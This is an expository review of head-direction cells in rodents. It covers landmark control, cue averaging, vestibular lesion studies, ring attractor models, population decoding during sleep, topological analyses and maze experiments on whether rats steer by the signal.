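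How far a card controls a rat's cells also depends on what the rat has learned about it. Knierim and colleagues (1995) repeatedly disoriented rats by turning them slowly before putting them in the cylinder, so the card appeared in a new direction each time relative to the rat's own sense of direction. Muller and colleagues report that these rats' cells did not follow the card when it moved between sessions, and that preferred directions drifted during a session even with the card in view. Knight and colleagues describe a weaker effect in the same study, with cells usually turning to within 15 degrees of the card whether or not the rats had been disoriented, but complete failures to follow it being more likely in the disoriented rats.

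The two summaries agree that a history of disorientation weakens landmark control. A later experiment by Goodridge and colleagues also suggests that this control depends on experience. They gave rats either one minute or eight minutes with a new card before turning it by 90 degrees. After eight minutes, the preferred directions of five cells rotated about 20 degrees less than the card, much as they would with a familiar one. After one minute, eight cells gave mixed results, rotating about 45 degrees less than the card on average. If the cells were visual detectors, one minute with the card should have been enough for them to follow it.

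### Stopping part of the way

Studies often find that cells' preferred directions rotate less than the landmarks do. *Entorhinal-retrosplenial circuits for allocentric-egocentric transformation of boundary coding* reports that a 90-degree rotation of the apparatus turned the preferred directions of 28 cells by a median of 62.9 degrees. According to Knight and colleagues, the experimenters in the 1990 paper moved the card in steps with the rat still inside for two of the cells, and the preferred directions of these cells rotated 30 to 60 degrees less than the card.

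Earlier studies, including one by Knierim and colleagues in 1998, had suggested a simpler rule, that head-direction cells follow landmarks when the conflict with self-motion is small and follow self-motion when it is large. Knight and colleagues tested this rule by increasing the conflict from day to day. Their rats foraged on a round platform in a dark, curtained enclosure, where the only landmark was a spot of light on the translucent wall. After four minutes the light went off, and ten seconds later another came on some distance round the wall. The lights alternated for five trials. They were 20 degrees apart on the first day, and the experimenters added 20 degrees on each later day, up to 180. The experimenters did not disorient the rats or clean the platform, so the rats' path integration and any smells on the floor continued to indicate the original direction.

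| Rotation of the light | Mean rotation of preferred directions | Share of the light's rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 12.8° | 64% |
| 40° | 19.8° | 49% |
| 60° | 42.6° | 71% |
| 80° | 60.4° | 75% |
| 100° | 73.1° | 73% |
| 120° | 91.3° | 76% |
| 140° | 70.3° | 50% |
| 160° | 48.7° | 30% |
| 180° | 30.9° | 17% |

The figures come from 17 cells in six rats. In most of the rats, individual cells settled on directions between full rotation and none, so the average was not just a mixture of trials with one or the other. One rat's cells switched more abruptly.

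An intermediate direction is hard to reconcile with the cells representing either direction relative to the light or the running total of the rat's turns. In the first case their preferred directions should have rotated as far as the light did, and in the second they should not have rotated at all. We would expect an intermediate direction if the cells represent something else that both the light and the rat's turns give evidence about, most obviously head direction relative to the stable surroundings.

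There is a standard formula for combining two such pieces of evidence. If the light indicates direction θ_L with error variance σ_L², and the background cues indicate θ_B with variance σ_B², the most accurate weighted average for modest disagreements is

θ = w θ_L + (1 − w) θ_B, where w = σ_B² / (σ_L² + σ_B²).

If the averaging were optimal, the light's weight of about 0.75 between 60 and 120 degrees would mean that the background cues had about three times the light's error variance. Nobody measured those variances, so the experiment cannot show that the averaging was optimal. A fixed weight also cannot explain the results beyond 120 degrees, where the light's influence fell sharply.

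By then the conflict was larger, and the rats had also spent about a week seeing the light in the wrong place. To separate these two effects, Knight and colleagues gave three new rats a conflict of 140 degrees from the start. The new rats' cells turned nearly the whole way, whereas those of the experienced rats had turned only half the way. This suggests that experience caused much of the shortfall, though the sample was only five cells, all in the retrosplenial cortex. In three of the experienced rats, the experimenters also moved the light unexpectedly in the opposite direction, and the cells fell short by the usual amount. The rats had apparently learned to give the light less weight, since cells that had learned a new fixed angle to it would have turned too far.

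The light had moved, while the background cues still indicated the room's orientation correctly. If the cells represent head direction relative to the room, their mean error grew from 13 degrees to 91 as the conflict increased to 120 degrees, then fell to 31 as the rats gained experience. If they represent direction relative to the light, the same experience steadily increased their error to 149 degrees. If learning tends to make a signal more accurate, the cells more likely represent direction relative to the room.

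A critic might answer that the network isn't estimating anything and is only being pulled by two inputs. Page, Walters and colleagues (2014), in *A theoretical account of cue averaging in the rodent head direction system*, simulated how that could work. Their model arranges the head-direction cells in a ring, where the cells near the current heading are active together in a "bump". A second ring of visual cells signals the bearing of the light and excites the matching part of the first. When the light moves, its input draws the bump towards the new position. As the bump slides, connections strengthen between the active visual cells and each head-direction cell it passes. The light's strongest connections therefore shift towards the bump, which stops before it has moved as far as the light. With the learning switched off, the bump moved as far as the light in every case except 180 degrees,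 where the light pulled equally in both directions and the bump did not move.

The model reproduces both the shortfall and the break at 120 degrees, and weakening the visual input makes the bump stop sooner. It explains how the cells might combine the cues, but not what the combination is for. The cells' heading signal could still be wrong even if this mechanism explains it, just as a thermostat's reading can be too high even though physics explains how it works.

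The speed of the reset matters in the model because a slow slide of the bump gives the connections time to change. During a slide, cells for directions between the old heading and the new one would fire although the head had never pointed there. Knight and colleagues point out that a very strong landmark might instead make activity vanish at one place on the ring and reappear at another, leaving no time for learning and producing full rotation. Recordings made after large rotations of the surrounding landmarks supported an abrupt jump, and showed that cells could update in as little as 80 milliseconds. The hippocampus may behave differently, as *Continuous rotation of allocentric spatial maps in the hippocampus during reorientation* (Lee, 2025) describes a gradual turn there.

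### When the landmarks retrain the sense of turning

In Knight's experiment the light lost influence because it disagreed with the rat's sense of its own movement. Landmarks can also correct path integration, which depends on a gain, the amount by which the signalled direction changes for each degree the animal senses itself turning. If the gain were 1.1 and a rat made ten full turns in the dark, its signal would finish one whole turn ahead and would be wrong for most of the time in between.

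In the 2025 preprint *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics*, Jayakumar, Sueoka and colleagues recorded head-direction cells and place cells together while what the animal saw persistently disagreed with its self-motion cues. The path-integration gain changed in the same way in both kinds of cell to fit the visual scene. An animal would experience a constant mismatch like this if its own sense of movement were miscalibrated. If a lamp instead appears somewhere new every few minutes, the lamp is more likely to be the unreliable cue.

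This makes k harder to measure, because the rat's sense of direction is not a fixed standard against which to compare the landmarks. It is also difficult to check while the landmarks are visible, because they override the path integrator and so mask its gain, as Park, Madhav and colleagues (2026) note in *Hippocampal theta frequency as a readout of path-integration recalibration*. They propose theta frequency as an indirect measure of the difference between this hidden gain and the gain the cells display.

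Jayakumar and colleagues also found an exception. The head-direction cells showed the new gain when the animal was moving forward, but not when it stood still and scanned with its head. The same head turn could therefore move the signal by different amounts depending on whether the animal was walking. Recordings made with a stationary card had given no reason to suspect this.

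## Destroying the sense of rotation: vestibular lesions

Path integration needs only a starting direction and a sense of how fast the head is turning. If an animal senses its head turning at ω degrees per second for a short time Δt, then

new heading = old heading + ω × Δt.

Suppose a rat faces north, turns right at 90 degrees per second for two seconds, then turns left at 60 degrees per second for one second. It has turned 180 degrees right and 60 degrees left, so it now faces 120 degrees clockwise from north.

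If the rat senses every turn as 2 percent slower than it is, it registers a full turn of 360 degrees as 352.8, and its estimate of its heading is off by 7.2 degrees. Turning back would cancel this error but not random ones.

The main sensors for turning are the semicircular canals of the inner ear, which are part of the vestibular system. When the head rotates, fluid in the canals lags behind and bends hair cells. The horizontal canals respond mainly to turns in the horizontal plane, while the otolith organs respond to tilt and to acceleration in a straight line. Yoder and Taube (2014), in *The vestibular contribution to the head direction signal and navigation*, trace the route from the ear through two small relays in the brainstem, the supragenual nucleus and the nucleus prepositus, to the dorsal tegmental nucleus, where neurons fire according to how fast the head is turning. This nucleus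 and the lateral mammillary nucleus send signals to each other, and the heading signal probably arises between them, before it reaches the anterior thalamus.

*Deciphering the hippocampal polyglot* describes head-direction cells as part of an "inertial guidance system" that relies mainly on signals of angular motion. If so, cells deprived of those signals should drift in the dark. The prediction was less clear for a lit and familiar cylinder, where the rat could use the white card to work out which way it was facing.

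### Eight cells before and after a toxin

Stackman and Taube (1997), in *Firing Properties of Head Direction Cells in the Rat Anterior Thalamic Nucleus*, recorded eight head-direction cells in five rats and confirmed that each cell's preferred direction followed the card when they moved it 90 degrees. They then injected sodium arsanilate, which kills the hair cells, through both eardrums.

One hour after the injection, most of the cells were still somewhat directional, but within 24 hours all eight had lost their directional firing, although the card was still in view. To follow the loss of vestibular function, Stackman and Taube laid each rat on its back and touched a sheet of Plexiglas to its feet. A normal rat quickly turns over, but one without vestibular function stays on its back. The cells lost their tuning at about the same pace as the rats lost this reflex.

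The shape of each cell's spikes stayed the same, so the electrodes were almost certainly still recording the same cells. Four days after the injection, the cells' average firing rates had not changed significantly, but their spikes were now spread over all head directions.

Stackman and Taube gave four more rats the toxin when they implanted the electrodes, and found no head-direction cells in them over several months of searching. Two rats that received salt water instead had normal head-direction cells, which suggests that puncturing the eardrum did not cause the loss. The toxin also damages hearing, which the salt water injections do not control for. Stackman and Taube thought deafness was an unlikely explanation because the cells normally rely more on sights than on sounds, and the rats could still see the card.

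### Narrowing down the cause

A toxin that kills hair cells also makes the vestibular nerve degenerate, so the head-direction cells might have failed because of slow changes further along the pathway. In 2002 Stackman and colleagues used tetrodotoxin, which blocks nerve impulses temporarily. According to *Vestibular pathways involved in cognition*, injecting it into the ears abolished the head-direction signal in the postsubiculum. It also disrupted place cells in the hippocampus, and *From ear to uncertainty* reports that this disruption began at once and wore off. Lasting brain damage therefore cannot explain the place cells' failure, and it probably doesn't explain the head-direction cells' failure either. Three months after permanent lesions, the head-direction signal had still not returned.

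The head-direction network needs information about turning from the ear, and a steady supply of impulses is not enough. Vestibular nerve fibres fire even when the head is still, and destroying the hair cells alters this resting activity as well as the response to turning. Muir and colleagues (2009), in *Disruption of the head direction cell signal after occlusion*, separated the two effects by plugging the semicircular canals of chinchillas, which stops the canals responding to rotation but leaves the resting activity intact. They found no direction-specific firing in the anterior thalamus afterwards.

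Damage to the brainstem relays has similar effects. *The nucleus prepositus hypoglossi contributes to head direction cell stability in rats* reports a total loss of direction-specific firing in the anterodorsal thalamus of rats whose nucleus prepositus had been destroyed, and cites earlier work in which lesions of the supragenual nucleus removed the cells' tuning. Jankowski, Ronnqvist and colleagues (2013) report in *The anterior thalamus provides a subcortical circuit supporting memory and spatial navigation* that after damage higher up, in the postsubiculum or the retrosplenial cortex, cells in the thalamus remain directional but landmarks control them less well.

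The most specific evidence comes from a strain of mice born with malformed horizontal canals. Their other canals and their otolith organs look normal. In 2016 researchers reported on 73 cells from the anterior thalamus of nine of these mice and 60 cells from eight littermates with normal canals. To measure a cell's tuning, they represented each head direction at which it fired as an arrow and averaged the arrows. The average has length 1 if a cell fires at only one head direction and 0 if it fires equally at all of them. With a threshold of 0.4, 21 of the 60 cells from the littermates counted as head-direction cells, and none of the 73 from the mice with malformed canals did. Seven of the 73 were weakly directional, with lengths between 0.2 and 0.4.

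Mice with defective otolith organs are less severely affected. Jankowski and colleagues describe cells in these mice that were directional throughout one recording session but were often no longer directional in a later one.

### What the loss of tuning rules out

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that head-direction cells respond to what the animal sees. The cells stayed sharply tuned when Taube and colleagues removed the card, but lost their tuning when Stackman and Taube destroyed the inner ear and left the card in place.

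One objection is that the lesions also impaired the rats' sight. The vestibular system drives a reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head moves, and without it the card may have looked blurred. Yoder and Taube reply that animals with blurred vision should do badly whenever they navigate by distant landmarks, but lesioned animals do badly on only some of these tasks. Rats with sodium arsanilate lesions, for example, could still find a water cup in one corner of a square arena when landmarks were visible, and had trouble only when there were none.

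The loss of tuning after vestibular lesions shows that the brain needs information about turning to produce the head-direction signal. It leaves open what the signal represents, which need not be the vestibular input. Similarly, a navigator out of sight of land may work out a ship's position from its speed, course and the time elapsed. If the speed instrument breaks, the navigator can no longer mark the ship's position on the chart, but the marks already there still represent positions rather than speeds.

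Other evidence makes it unlikely that the cells encode turning. When a rat sits still, its canals respond in the same way whether it faces north or south, but its head-direction cells do not. The cells could more plausibly encode the running total of the rat's turns, but their preferred directions jumped when Goodridge and Taube put the card back, which counts against this explanation.

### Bursts without a heading

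Many of the cells that remain after vestibular damage fire in bursts. Stackman and Taube found 27 such cells in their lesioned rats. Each produced two to five bursts a minute, with 20 to 40 spikes per burst, at apparently random head directions. Eleven of them were on wires that had earlier picked up head-direction cells. But Stackman and Taube doubted that the lesion had turned head-direction cells into bursting cells, because none of the five cells whose records they published from before and after the lesion had started to burst.

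Muir and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from pairs of cells in their chinchillas. In a normal animal, if one cell prefers north and another north-east, the north cell fires first when the animal turns right and second when it turns left. The bursting cells in the chinchillas also fired in an order that depended on the direction of the turn, although neither cell's firing was related to the animal's heading. Muir and colleagues inferred that these were disrupted head-direction cells, in a network that could still produce its usual activity but could not keep it aligned with the head. One would expect this of a ring attractor, a network whose own connections keep its activity in a single bump. The order of firing also suggests that some information about turning still reached the network, perhaps from the muscles or from motor commands.

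The mice with malformed canals provide weaker support. Their bursts were shorter and averaged about 18 spikes, against 36 in their littermates. However, these mice turned their heads much faster, and any bump that moves with the head passes a given cell sooner in a fast turn. At any given turning speed, the head turned through about the same angle during a burst in both groups, so the bursts lasted about equally long. But only one of six pairs of bursting cells fired in a clear sequence, and its order did not reverse when the mouse turned the other way.

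If the network survives, its activity at any moment still corresponds to some heading, usually a wrong one, whereas if it has broken down, its activity doesn't correspond to any heading. A single cell's tuning curve would be flat in both cases.

### Movement and arousal

Animals with damaged inner ears hold their heads oddly, move differently and may be less alert, any of which could affect the cells. In the 1997 experiment, however, the rats' movement and the cells' tuning changed at different times. The rats moved least one hour after the injection, when most of the cells were still partly directional. By four days, the rats were covering as much ground as before, at the same average speed, but the cells had no directional tuning. The rats made fewer slow head turns, but faster turns normally raise these cells' firing rates.

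The mice with malformed canals are harder to interpret because they circle and are hyperactive. Their heads turned at an average of 332 degrees per second, compared with 136 for their littermates. When the researchers reanalysed only the periods when the head turned slower than 180 degrees per second, the average arrow of the bursting cells lengthened from 0.11 to 0.15, and no cell reached 0.4.

Experiments on intact animals show more directly that head-direction cells do not depend on normal movement. Jankowski and colleagues describe work by Shinder and Taube, who fixed a rat's head and body to a platform and turned the platform. The cells fired as fast as when the rat moved by itself, and remained directional in the dark. Earlier studies that found weaker firing in restrained rats had not completely fixed the head.

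Low arousal is also a poor explanation, because the lesioned rats kept searching for pellets and the cells' average firing rates did not fall significantly.

### Spinning rats with intact ears

Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022), in *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, disturbed information about turning by spinning normal rats, rather than removing it with lesions. They recorded 71 cells in the anterior thalamus of 15 rats. Some rats stood unrestrained on a platform that an experimenter turned back and forth, at average speeds of 111 or about 190 degrees per second, or in one direction at about 260. Others had their heads fixed while a motor turned them at about 186 degrees per second. The rats were either in the light or blindfolded in the dark.

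The cells kept firing at the same average rate, but the faster the rotation, the less their firing depended on head direction. Darkness also weakened this tuning, but much less than speed did. Landmarks had a larger effect on stability. In the light, the remaining tuning stayed close to the cell's original preferred direction, but it drifted when unrestrained rats were in the dark. Since tuning weakened even when preferred directions were stable, slow drift cannot account for all of the loss. Grieves and colleagues concluded that landmarks keep the signal stable and that vestibular input probably keeps it directional.

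When the rats' heads were fixed, preferred directions shifted slightly with each turn, as if the network's estimate of rotation speed were 3.5 to 5 degrees per second too low. That is an error of 2 to 3 percent, or about 7 to 10 degrees per full turn. The error was about the same size in the light, so a visible landmark does not immediately correct every error.

Grieves and colleagues did not test whether the rats were disoriented. After the fastest spins, blindfolded rats kept turning in the same direction in 71 percent of sessions, against 48 percent expected by chance, possibly because they felt themselves turning the other way and were compensating. Their cells became directional again within two minutes, but with preferred directions at random angles to the original ones. The cells may have encoded the wrong heading, or their preferred directions may have been set by smells on the platform,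 which did not necessarily stop in its original orientation.

The rats with fixed heads provide a clearer case of error. When the motor stopped in the dark, cells fired three to five more bursts. The first bursts came about two seconds apart, roughly the time one full turn had taken, and the gaps then lengthened. The cells fired as if the head were still turning and gradually slowing down, though it was not moving. These bursts did not occur in the light. Grieves and colleagues attribute the bursts to a brainstem mechanism that prolongs vestibular signals.

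## Cells that keep their relations: paired recordings, sleep and the ring

A flat tuning curve from one cell cannot show whether the head-direction network has broken down or is signalling wrong headings, but recording two cells at once can. Suppose one cell prefers north and the other east. If the network is intact but misaligned by 50 degrees, both preferred directions will have turned by 50 degrees and will still be 90 degrees apart.

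In their 1990 experiments, Taube and colleagues twice recorded a pair of head-direction cells simultaneously. After every change to the rat's surroundings, the two cells' preferred directions turned by the same angle. The researchers inferred "a fixed mapping of the population onto direction within the environment", in which moving the cue card or changing the enclosure alters only the reference direction.

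Two pairs are weak evidence for a claim about a whole population, but later recordings agreed. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, reported that in every pair recorded up to then, whatever shifted one cell's preferred direction shifted the other's by the same amount. In one of their illustrations, a wire accidentally picked up spikes from a second cell, which appear as a tail on the first cell's tuning curve. When the curve drifted from west to south-south-west over a few minutes, the tail moved with it.

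These pairs count against the idea that each cell responds to its own stimulus, such as the card for one and a smell on the floor for another. If that were so, moving the card would have shifted the preferred directions of some cells but not others. However, *Non-rhythmic head-direction cells in the parahippocampal region* describes directional cells near the hippocampus whose tuning often changed differently from cell to cell. By contrast, *Intrinsic Bipolar Head-Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* reports that even cells with two preferred directions drifted together with ordinary head-direction cells. The fixed mapping therefore holds for many directional cells but not all.

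### A network that holds one bump

The usual explanation for the fixed mapping is a ring attractor. In the version that Skaggs and colleagues proposed, the cells lie around an imaginary circle in order of preferred direction. (They are not physically arranged this way in a rodent's brain, although the corresponding cells in a fly are.) Each cell excites its neighbours on the circle and inhibits the cells further away. If the cells for north fire slightly more than the rest, they excite one another and suppress the others until a single bump of activity remains.

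In symbols, let h_i be the total input to cell i, f(h_i) its firing rate, θ_i its preferred direction and I_i whatever input arrives from outside the ring. Then

τ dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J(θ_i − θ_j) f(h_j) + I_i,

where τ sets how quickly the input fades, and J, the strength of a connection, is positive between cells with similar preferred directions and negative between the rest. Since J depends only on the difference between two preferred directions, a bump at north is exactly as stable as a bump anywhere else. Without outside input it stays where it is, and so the network remembers a heading.

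To move the bump, Skaggs and colleagues added two sets of "rotation cells", one for right turns and one for left. Each rotation cell receives input from the head-direction cell at its own place on the circle and from vestibular neurons that respond to turns in its direction, and it fires only when both inputs arrive. When a rat facing north turns right, the right-turn cells at north become active and excite the head-direction cells just to the right of the bump. The bump moves there and activates the next right-turn cells, and this repeats until the turn ends. A faster turn produces a stronger vestibular signal, which moves the bump faster, and with the right gain the bump turns at the same speed as the head.

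As in the later model by Page and colleagues, visual neurons that respond to a landmark strengthen their connections with the head-direction cells that are active at the same time. Neurons that respond to a card form strong connections with a few head-direction cells if the card always lies in the same direction, but weak connections with many if it keeps turning up in new directions. This would explain why the card had so little control over the head-direction cells of rats that Knierim and colleagues had repeatedly disoriented.

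The heading signal probably arises in the brainstem, whereas the cells resembling rotation cells that Skaggs and colleagues could cite were in the cortex. Taube, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The head-direction signal is generated from two types of head direction cells*, found brainstem cells that respond to both head direction and turning speed, alongside head-direction cells that turning speed does not affect. In the anterior thalamus, head-direction cells were rarely sensitive to turning speed. The brainstem therefore contains the kinds of cell that the model needs, although nobody has traced their connections round a ring.

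A ring attractor should also withstand interference with any one cell, because the rest of the bump outweighs it. In 2018 researchers strongly stimulated single head-direction cells and found that their tuning did not change. This result is consistent with a ring, but equally consistent with cells that get their tuning from elsewhere and don't influence one another. In either case, an experimenter has to move the whole bump to change the signalled heading.

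### Reading an angle from many cells

One way to read a heading from a population is to treat each cell as an arrow that points in its preferred direction and is as long as its firing rate, and then add the arrows. If cell i has preferred direction θ_i and rate r_i,

x = Σ r_i cos θ_i and y = Σ r_i sin θ_i,

and the signalled direction is the angle of the arrow (x, y). This sum is called the population vector.

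Suppose four broadly tuned cells prefer north, east, south and west (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, counting clockwise) and fire at 30, 20, 2 and 3 spikes per second. Then x = 30 − 2 = 28 and y = 20 − 3 = 17. The angle whose tangent is 17/28 is 31 degrees, so the cells signal a heading 31 degrees east of north. Doubling all four rates leaves the answer the same, but adding 90 degrees to every cell's label changes it to 121 degrees. The experimenter can't tell from the firing rates which set of labels to use, and takes the labels from tuning curves after choosing what to call north.

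The population vector also returns a single angle when the activity has two bumps. Equal bumps at north and east give north-east, where the cells may be silent. It therefore cannot settle whether the bump slides or jumps when a landmark moves. Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*, reconstructed the whole profile of activity instead. They weighted each cell's tuning curve f_i(θ) by its activity r_i(t) at that moment:

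A(θ, t) = Σ f_i(θ) r_i(t) / Σ f_i(θ).

Ajabi and colleagues recorded up to 255 cells at once in the anterior thalamus of mice on a small platform inside a circular screen, where the only landmark was a white stripe. The stripe vanished for two minutes and then reappeared 90 degrees away, and the bump turned to match. It always passed through all the intermediate angles, and no second bump appeared. Some of these resets took more than 30 seconds. Earlier recordings had found abrupt jumps, and Ajabi and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour, familiarity or apparatus may explain the discrepancy. Their decoder pooled about a sixth of a second of activity, which is too coarse to follow an abrupt jump, but the slow resets were clearly gradual.

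While the screen was dark, the bump drifted in a way that depended on how long the mice had seen the stripe in its new position. After only 20 seconds, the bump tended to return to its original alignment. After two minutes, the return was much weaker. In another experiment, the stripe moved round the screen at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second for seven minutes. The bump followed it and kept turning at a similar speed after the stripe had gone. A population can therefore signal one definite heading at every moment, even when that heading differs from the head's actual direction in the room for minutes at a time.

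### Relations that survive sleep

If all the cells took their directions from a single outside source, their preferred directions would also turn together. Researchers can test this explanation during sleep, when landmarks are out of sight and the head is still. In a 2015 study, researchers recorded groups of cells in the anterior thalamus and postsubiculum of seven mice while the mice foraged and slept. In waking mice, cells with preferred directions less than 60 degrees apart tended to fire together, and cells with preferred directions further apart tended not to. The same relations held during sleep across more than 900 pairs of cells in the thalamus.

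Researchers used each cell's waking tuning curve to decode a direction from the cells' activity during sleep. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the decoded direction changed at about the speed of waking head turns. In slow-wave sleep, it changed about ten times as fast. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* reports that the relations between cells are almost perfectly preserved in the thalamus, but much less so among the postsubicular cells that also carry the most information about place.

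A sleeping mouse's head points one way while the bump moves around the ring, so the firing carries no information about where the head is pointing. Calling the decoded direction a heading assumes that the waking labels still apply. *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* gives some independent support for this assumption, because the direction of eye movements predicted which way the decoded heading turned. At least one of the waking links between the bump's movement and turning therefore persists in sleep.

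The relations also appear very early in life. Bassett, Wills and Cacucci (2018), in *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit*, recorded 1,276 cells from 21 rat pups aged 12 to 21 days. At 13 and 14 days, before the pups' eyes had opened, the cells' preferred directions were stable in a box 20 centimetres wide but drifted in one 62 centimetres wide. Even cells with no significant tuning in the large box kept the same relations to one another as in the small one. At 12 days the cells were unstable in both boxes, but many pairs were already coordinated.

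Some models of the ring's development assume that the cells learn their connections from a distant landmark. The pups' cells had these connections before any landmark the researchers tried could anchor their preferred directions, which suggests that the ring organises itself. The preferred directions drifted because the bump moved less than the head did in each turn. This error was smaller near the corners of the large box, so the pups were probably using the corners to correct it.

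### Finding the ring without the heading

All these decoders require measurements of the head's direction. In 2019 researchers reanalysed the 2015 recordings without using those measurements. At any moment, the firing rates of N cells define a point in an N-dimensional space. Over a session the points form a cloud. If the cells encode only heading, the cloud should follow a closed loop, however crumpled.

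The researchers looked for a loop by drawing a ball around every point and growing the balls until they overlapped. Chance gaps in the cloud produce small loops that soon fill in, while a real loop persists over a wide range of ball sizes. The researchers found one loop that persisted. They then fitted a closed curve to the points, converted distance along the curve into an angle, and assigned each moment the angle of the nearest point on the curve.

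They compared these angles with the measured head direction only afterwards. They could choose the curve's zero point and the direction of counting, but they did not stretch any part of it. The typical error was under 29 degrees in three of the seven mice, and the researchers based their detailed analyses on those three. Equal turns of the head took up roughly equal lengths of the curve, as expected if a turning signal of a given strength always moves the bump by the same amount. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* also found a ring in published recordings from these brain areas, during both wakefulness and REM sleep.

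The ring angle accounted for the cells' firing better than the measured heading did. In one session, 25 percent of the shared variation between cells remained after the researchers allowed for head direction, but only 6 percent after they allowed for the ring angle. The cells' firing was therefore coordinated more closely between cells than with the measured heading. The mouse may sometimes have been mistaken about its heading, or the cells may have signalled where the head was about to point. Errors in tracking the head could also have contributed.

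The researchers concluded that the thalamic cells collectively encode one variable in waking mice "and no other", as far as the noise in the data allowed them to tell. Ajabi and colleagues found a second variable, the population's total activity, when they moved the stripe. Total activity fell as the bump turned towards the stripe's new position, and fell further when the bump turned fast. In the dark, it was highest when the signalled heading pointed to where the stripe had been. The bump's height thus carries information that its position does not. In non-REM sleep, the height varies so much that the population's states form a cone instead of a ring.

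### Which circle?

A ring shows that a population carries a circular variable. Whether it also helps to show *which* variable depends on one's view of representation. On one view, a representation has its content partly because its parts relate to one another as the things it represents do. For example, the arrangement of streets on a map helps make it a map of one town rather than another. Similarly, neighbouring states of the ring correspond to neighbouring headings, and a full turn returns both the head and the bump of activity to where they started.

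The ring's structure does rule out some alternatives to heading. Running speed and distance from the card do not return to their starting value as they steadily increase, and a rat's position on the floor varies in two dimensions, so none of these could be the single variable that the ring represents. The structure also helps explain why the network works. Neighbouring states stand for neighbouring headings, so a turning signal can update the heading just by pushing the bump along the ring.

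But many variables are circular, including direction of travel, direction of gaze and time of day. The 2019 researchers started from the premise that if a circuit's main role is to represent a variable, its activity will have the same shape as that variable. Even if this is true, the converse does not follow, since variables with different meanings can have the same shape.

The navigation system itself contains examples. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* describes "internal direction" cells, whose signalled direction swings left and right in time with the theta rhythm. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* models such cells as a ring attractor, using an equation like the one above with an added input for the goal's direction. If that model is right, a ring of the same shape carries a direction other than heading, and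 the difference must lie in what the ring is connected to.

The shape of a ring also can't determine which point on it stands for north. A perfectly even ring looks the same after any rotation, which allows the bump to rest anywhere on it, and also looks the same when reflected in a mirror. The 2019 researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a direction of counting before they could compare their angles with the head's.

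A defender of the structural view can reply that the ring's movements are part of its structure too. Let φ be the angle that the ring represents and ω the speed at which the head turns. If the bump keeps pace with the head, then

dφ/dt = ω, and therefore φ = head direction + a constant.

This rules out time of day, which changes while the head is still, and the directions of travel and gaze, which don't always turn with the head. Only the constant remains undetermined. It sets which direction counts as zero, and Taube and colleagues changed it whenever they moved the card.

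The reply works, but it relies on more than structure, because ω is the speed of an actual head that is causally connected to the ring. It also assumes that the bump moves as fast as the head, but in the rat pups it moved more slowly. If the ring represented whatever its activity fit best, the pups' ring would correctly represent some fraction of their turning. Bassett and colleagues treat the shortfall as an error, which makes sense only if the ring is supposed to keep up with the head. Whether it is supposed to depends on what the animal uses it for.

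## Whether rats act on the signal: mazes and homing

In 2012, 22 years after the first full papers described head-direction cells as signalling head direction, Valerio and Taube wrote that there was little evidence linking the cells to spatial behaviour.

Van der Meer had already put the supposed link into a testable form, the "neural compass hypothesis". It holds that a rat that remembers a goal's direction relative to some reference direction can use the cells' signal, measured from the same reference, to reach the goal without external cues. If a task requires this, destroying the head-direction system should ruin the rat's performance, and the direction the rat takes should depend on the state of its cells. The hypothesis allows that rats may have the signal without using it, which makes it more plausible but also harder to refute.

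### A curtain that turned both the cells and the rats

The earliest experiments used radial mazes, in which several arms lead out from a centre. In 1993 Mizumori and Williams recorded two cells in the lateral dorsal thalamus while rats learned such a maze. As Dudchenko and colleagues report, the more directional the cells were, the better the rats performed. In darkness, the cells became unstable and the rats did worse. But darkness also hides the landmarks a rat can use to recognise the right arm, so it may have affected the cells and the rats' choices separately.

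Dudchenko and Taube (1997) compared the cells' preferred directions with the arms that rats chose in a radial maze. They surrounded the maze with a black curtain, hung a white curtain on part of it, and rewarded rats for choosing the arm at a fixed angle to the white curtain. When they moved the white curtain by 90 or 180 degrees, the cells' preferred directions usually turned with it, and the rats usually chose the corresponding arm. In the few cases where the cells did not follow the white curtain, the rats chose wrongly. Occasionally a rat also chose wrongly when its cells were in their usual alignment with the white curtain.

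This is what one would expect if the rats were steering by the cells. But Dudchenko and Taube acknowledged that the curtain could have controlled the cells and the choices independently. The rats also made no mistake, because the food lay at a fixed angle to the curtain. A rat could find it by using the curtain as its reference direction, with or without the cells.

### Choices that did not follow the cells

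Muir and Taube (2004) led rats along a single roundabout route to water, then tested them on a "sunburst" maze with several routes, one of which went straight to the water. Edward Tolman had used this design in the 1940s to argue that rats can learn the direction of a goal as well as the turns that lead to it. The cells' preferred directions stayed aligned with the start of the maze, which was the same as in training, but the rats' choices varied from trial to trial. The rats may never have learned where the water was, and without that knowledge a reliable heading signal would be of little use to them.

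Rats also choose correctly when their cells have shifted, which is harder to explain. In *On the behavioral significance of head direction cells*, Golob (2001) trained rats to find water in one corner of a square box with a cue card on one wall. The rats chose the right corner about 77 percent of the time. In a rectangular box with the same card, they chose the corresponding corner 78 percent of the time, where chance was 25 percent. Yet the cells' preferred directions shifted in 92 percent of these rectangular-box tests. *Learning & Memory in the Head Direction Cell Circuit*, Taube's lecture on these and later experiments, gives the count as 12 of 13 sessions, with shifts of more than 72 degrees. If the rats had remembered the corner's direction from the square box and followed their cells, most should have gone to the wrong corner.

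Van der Meer argues that the cells may have adopted a new reference direction in the rectangle, as they often do when an enclosure has a new shape. The rat could still use the signal once it had learned the corner's direction relative to the new reference. Similarly, when researchers changed a box from black to white, rats' hippocampal place cells changed their firing completely, but the rats found the food nearly as well as before, even though they had needed an intact hippocampus to learn the task. So a mismatch between the cells' firing and the rat's choices does not prove that the cells are unnecessary.

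The argument is less convincing for another recording that Taube shows. On two consecutive trials in the rectangle, the same cell had different preferred directions, but the rat chose the correct corner both times. To use the signal, the rat would have had to work out the corner's direction again on each trial, presumably by looking at the card, and if it could do that, it didn't need the cells to find the corner.

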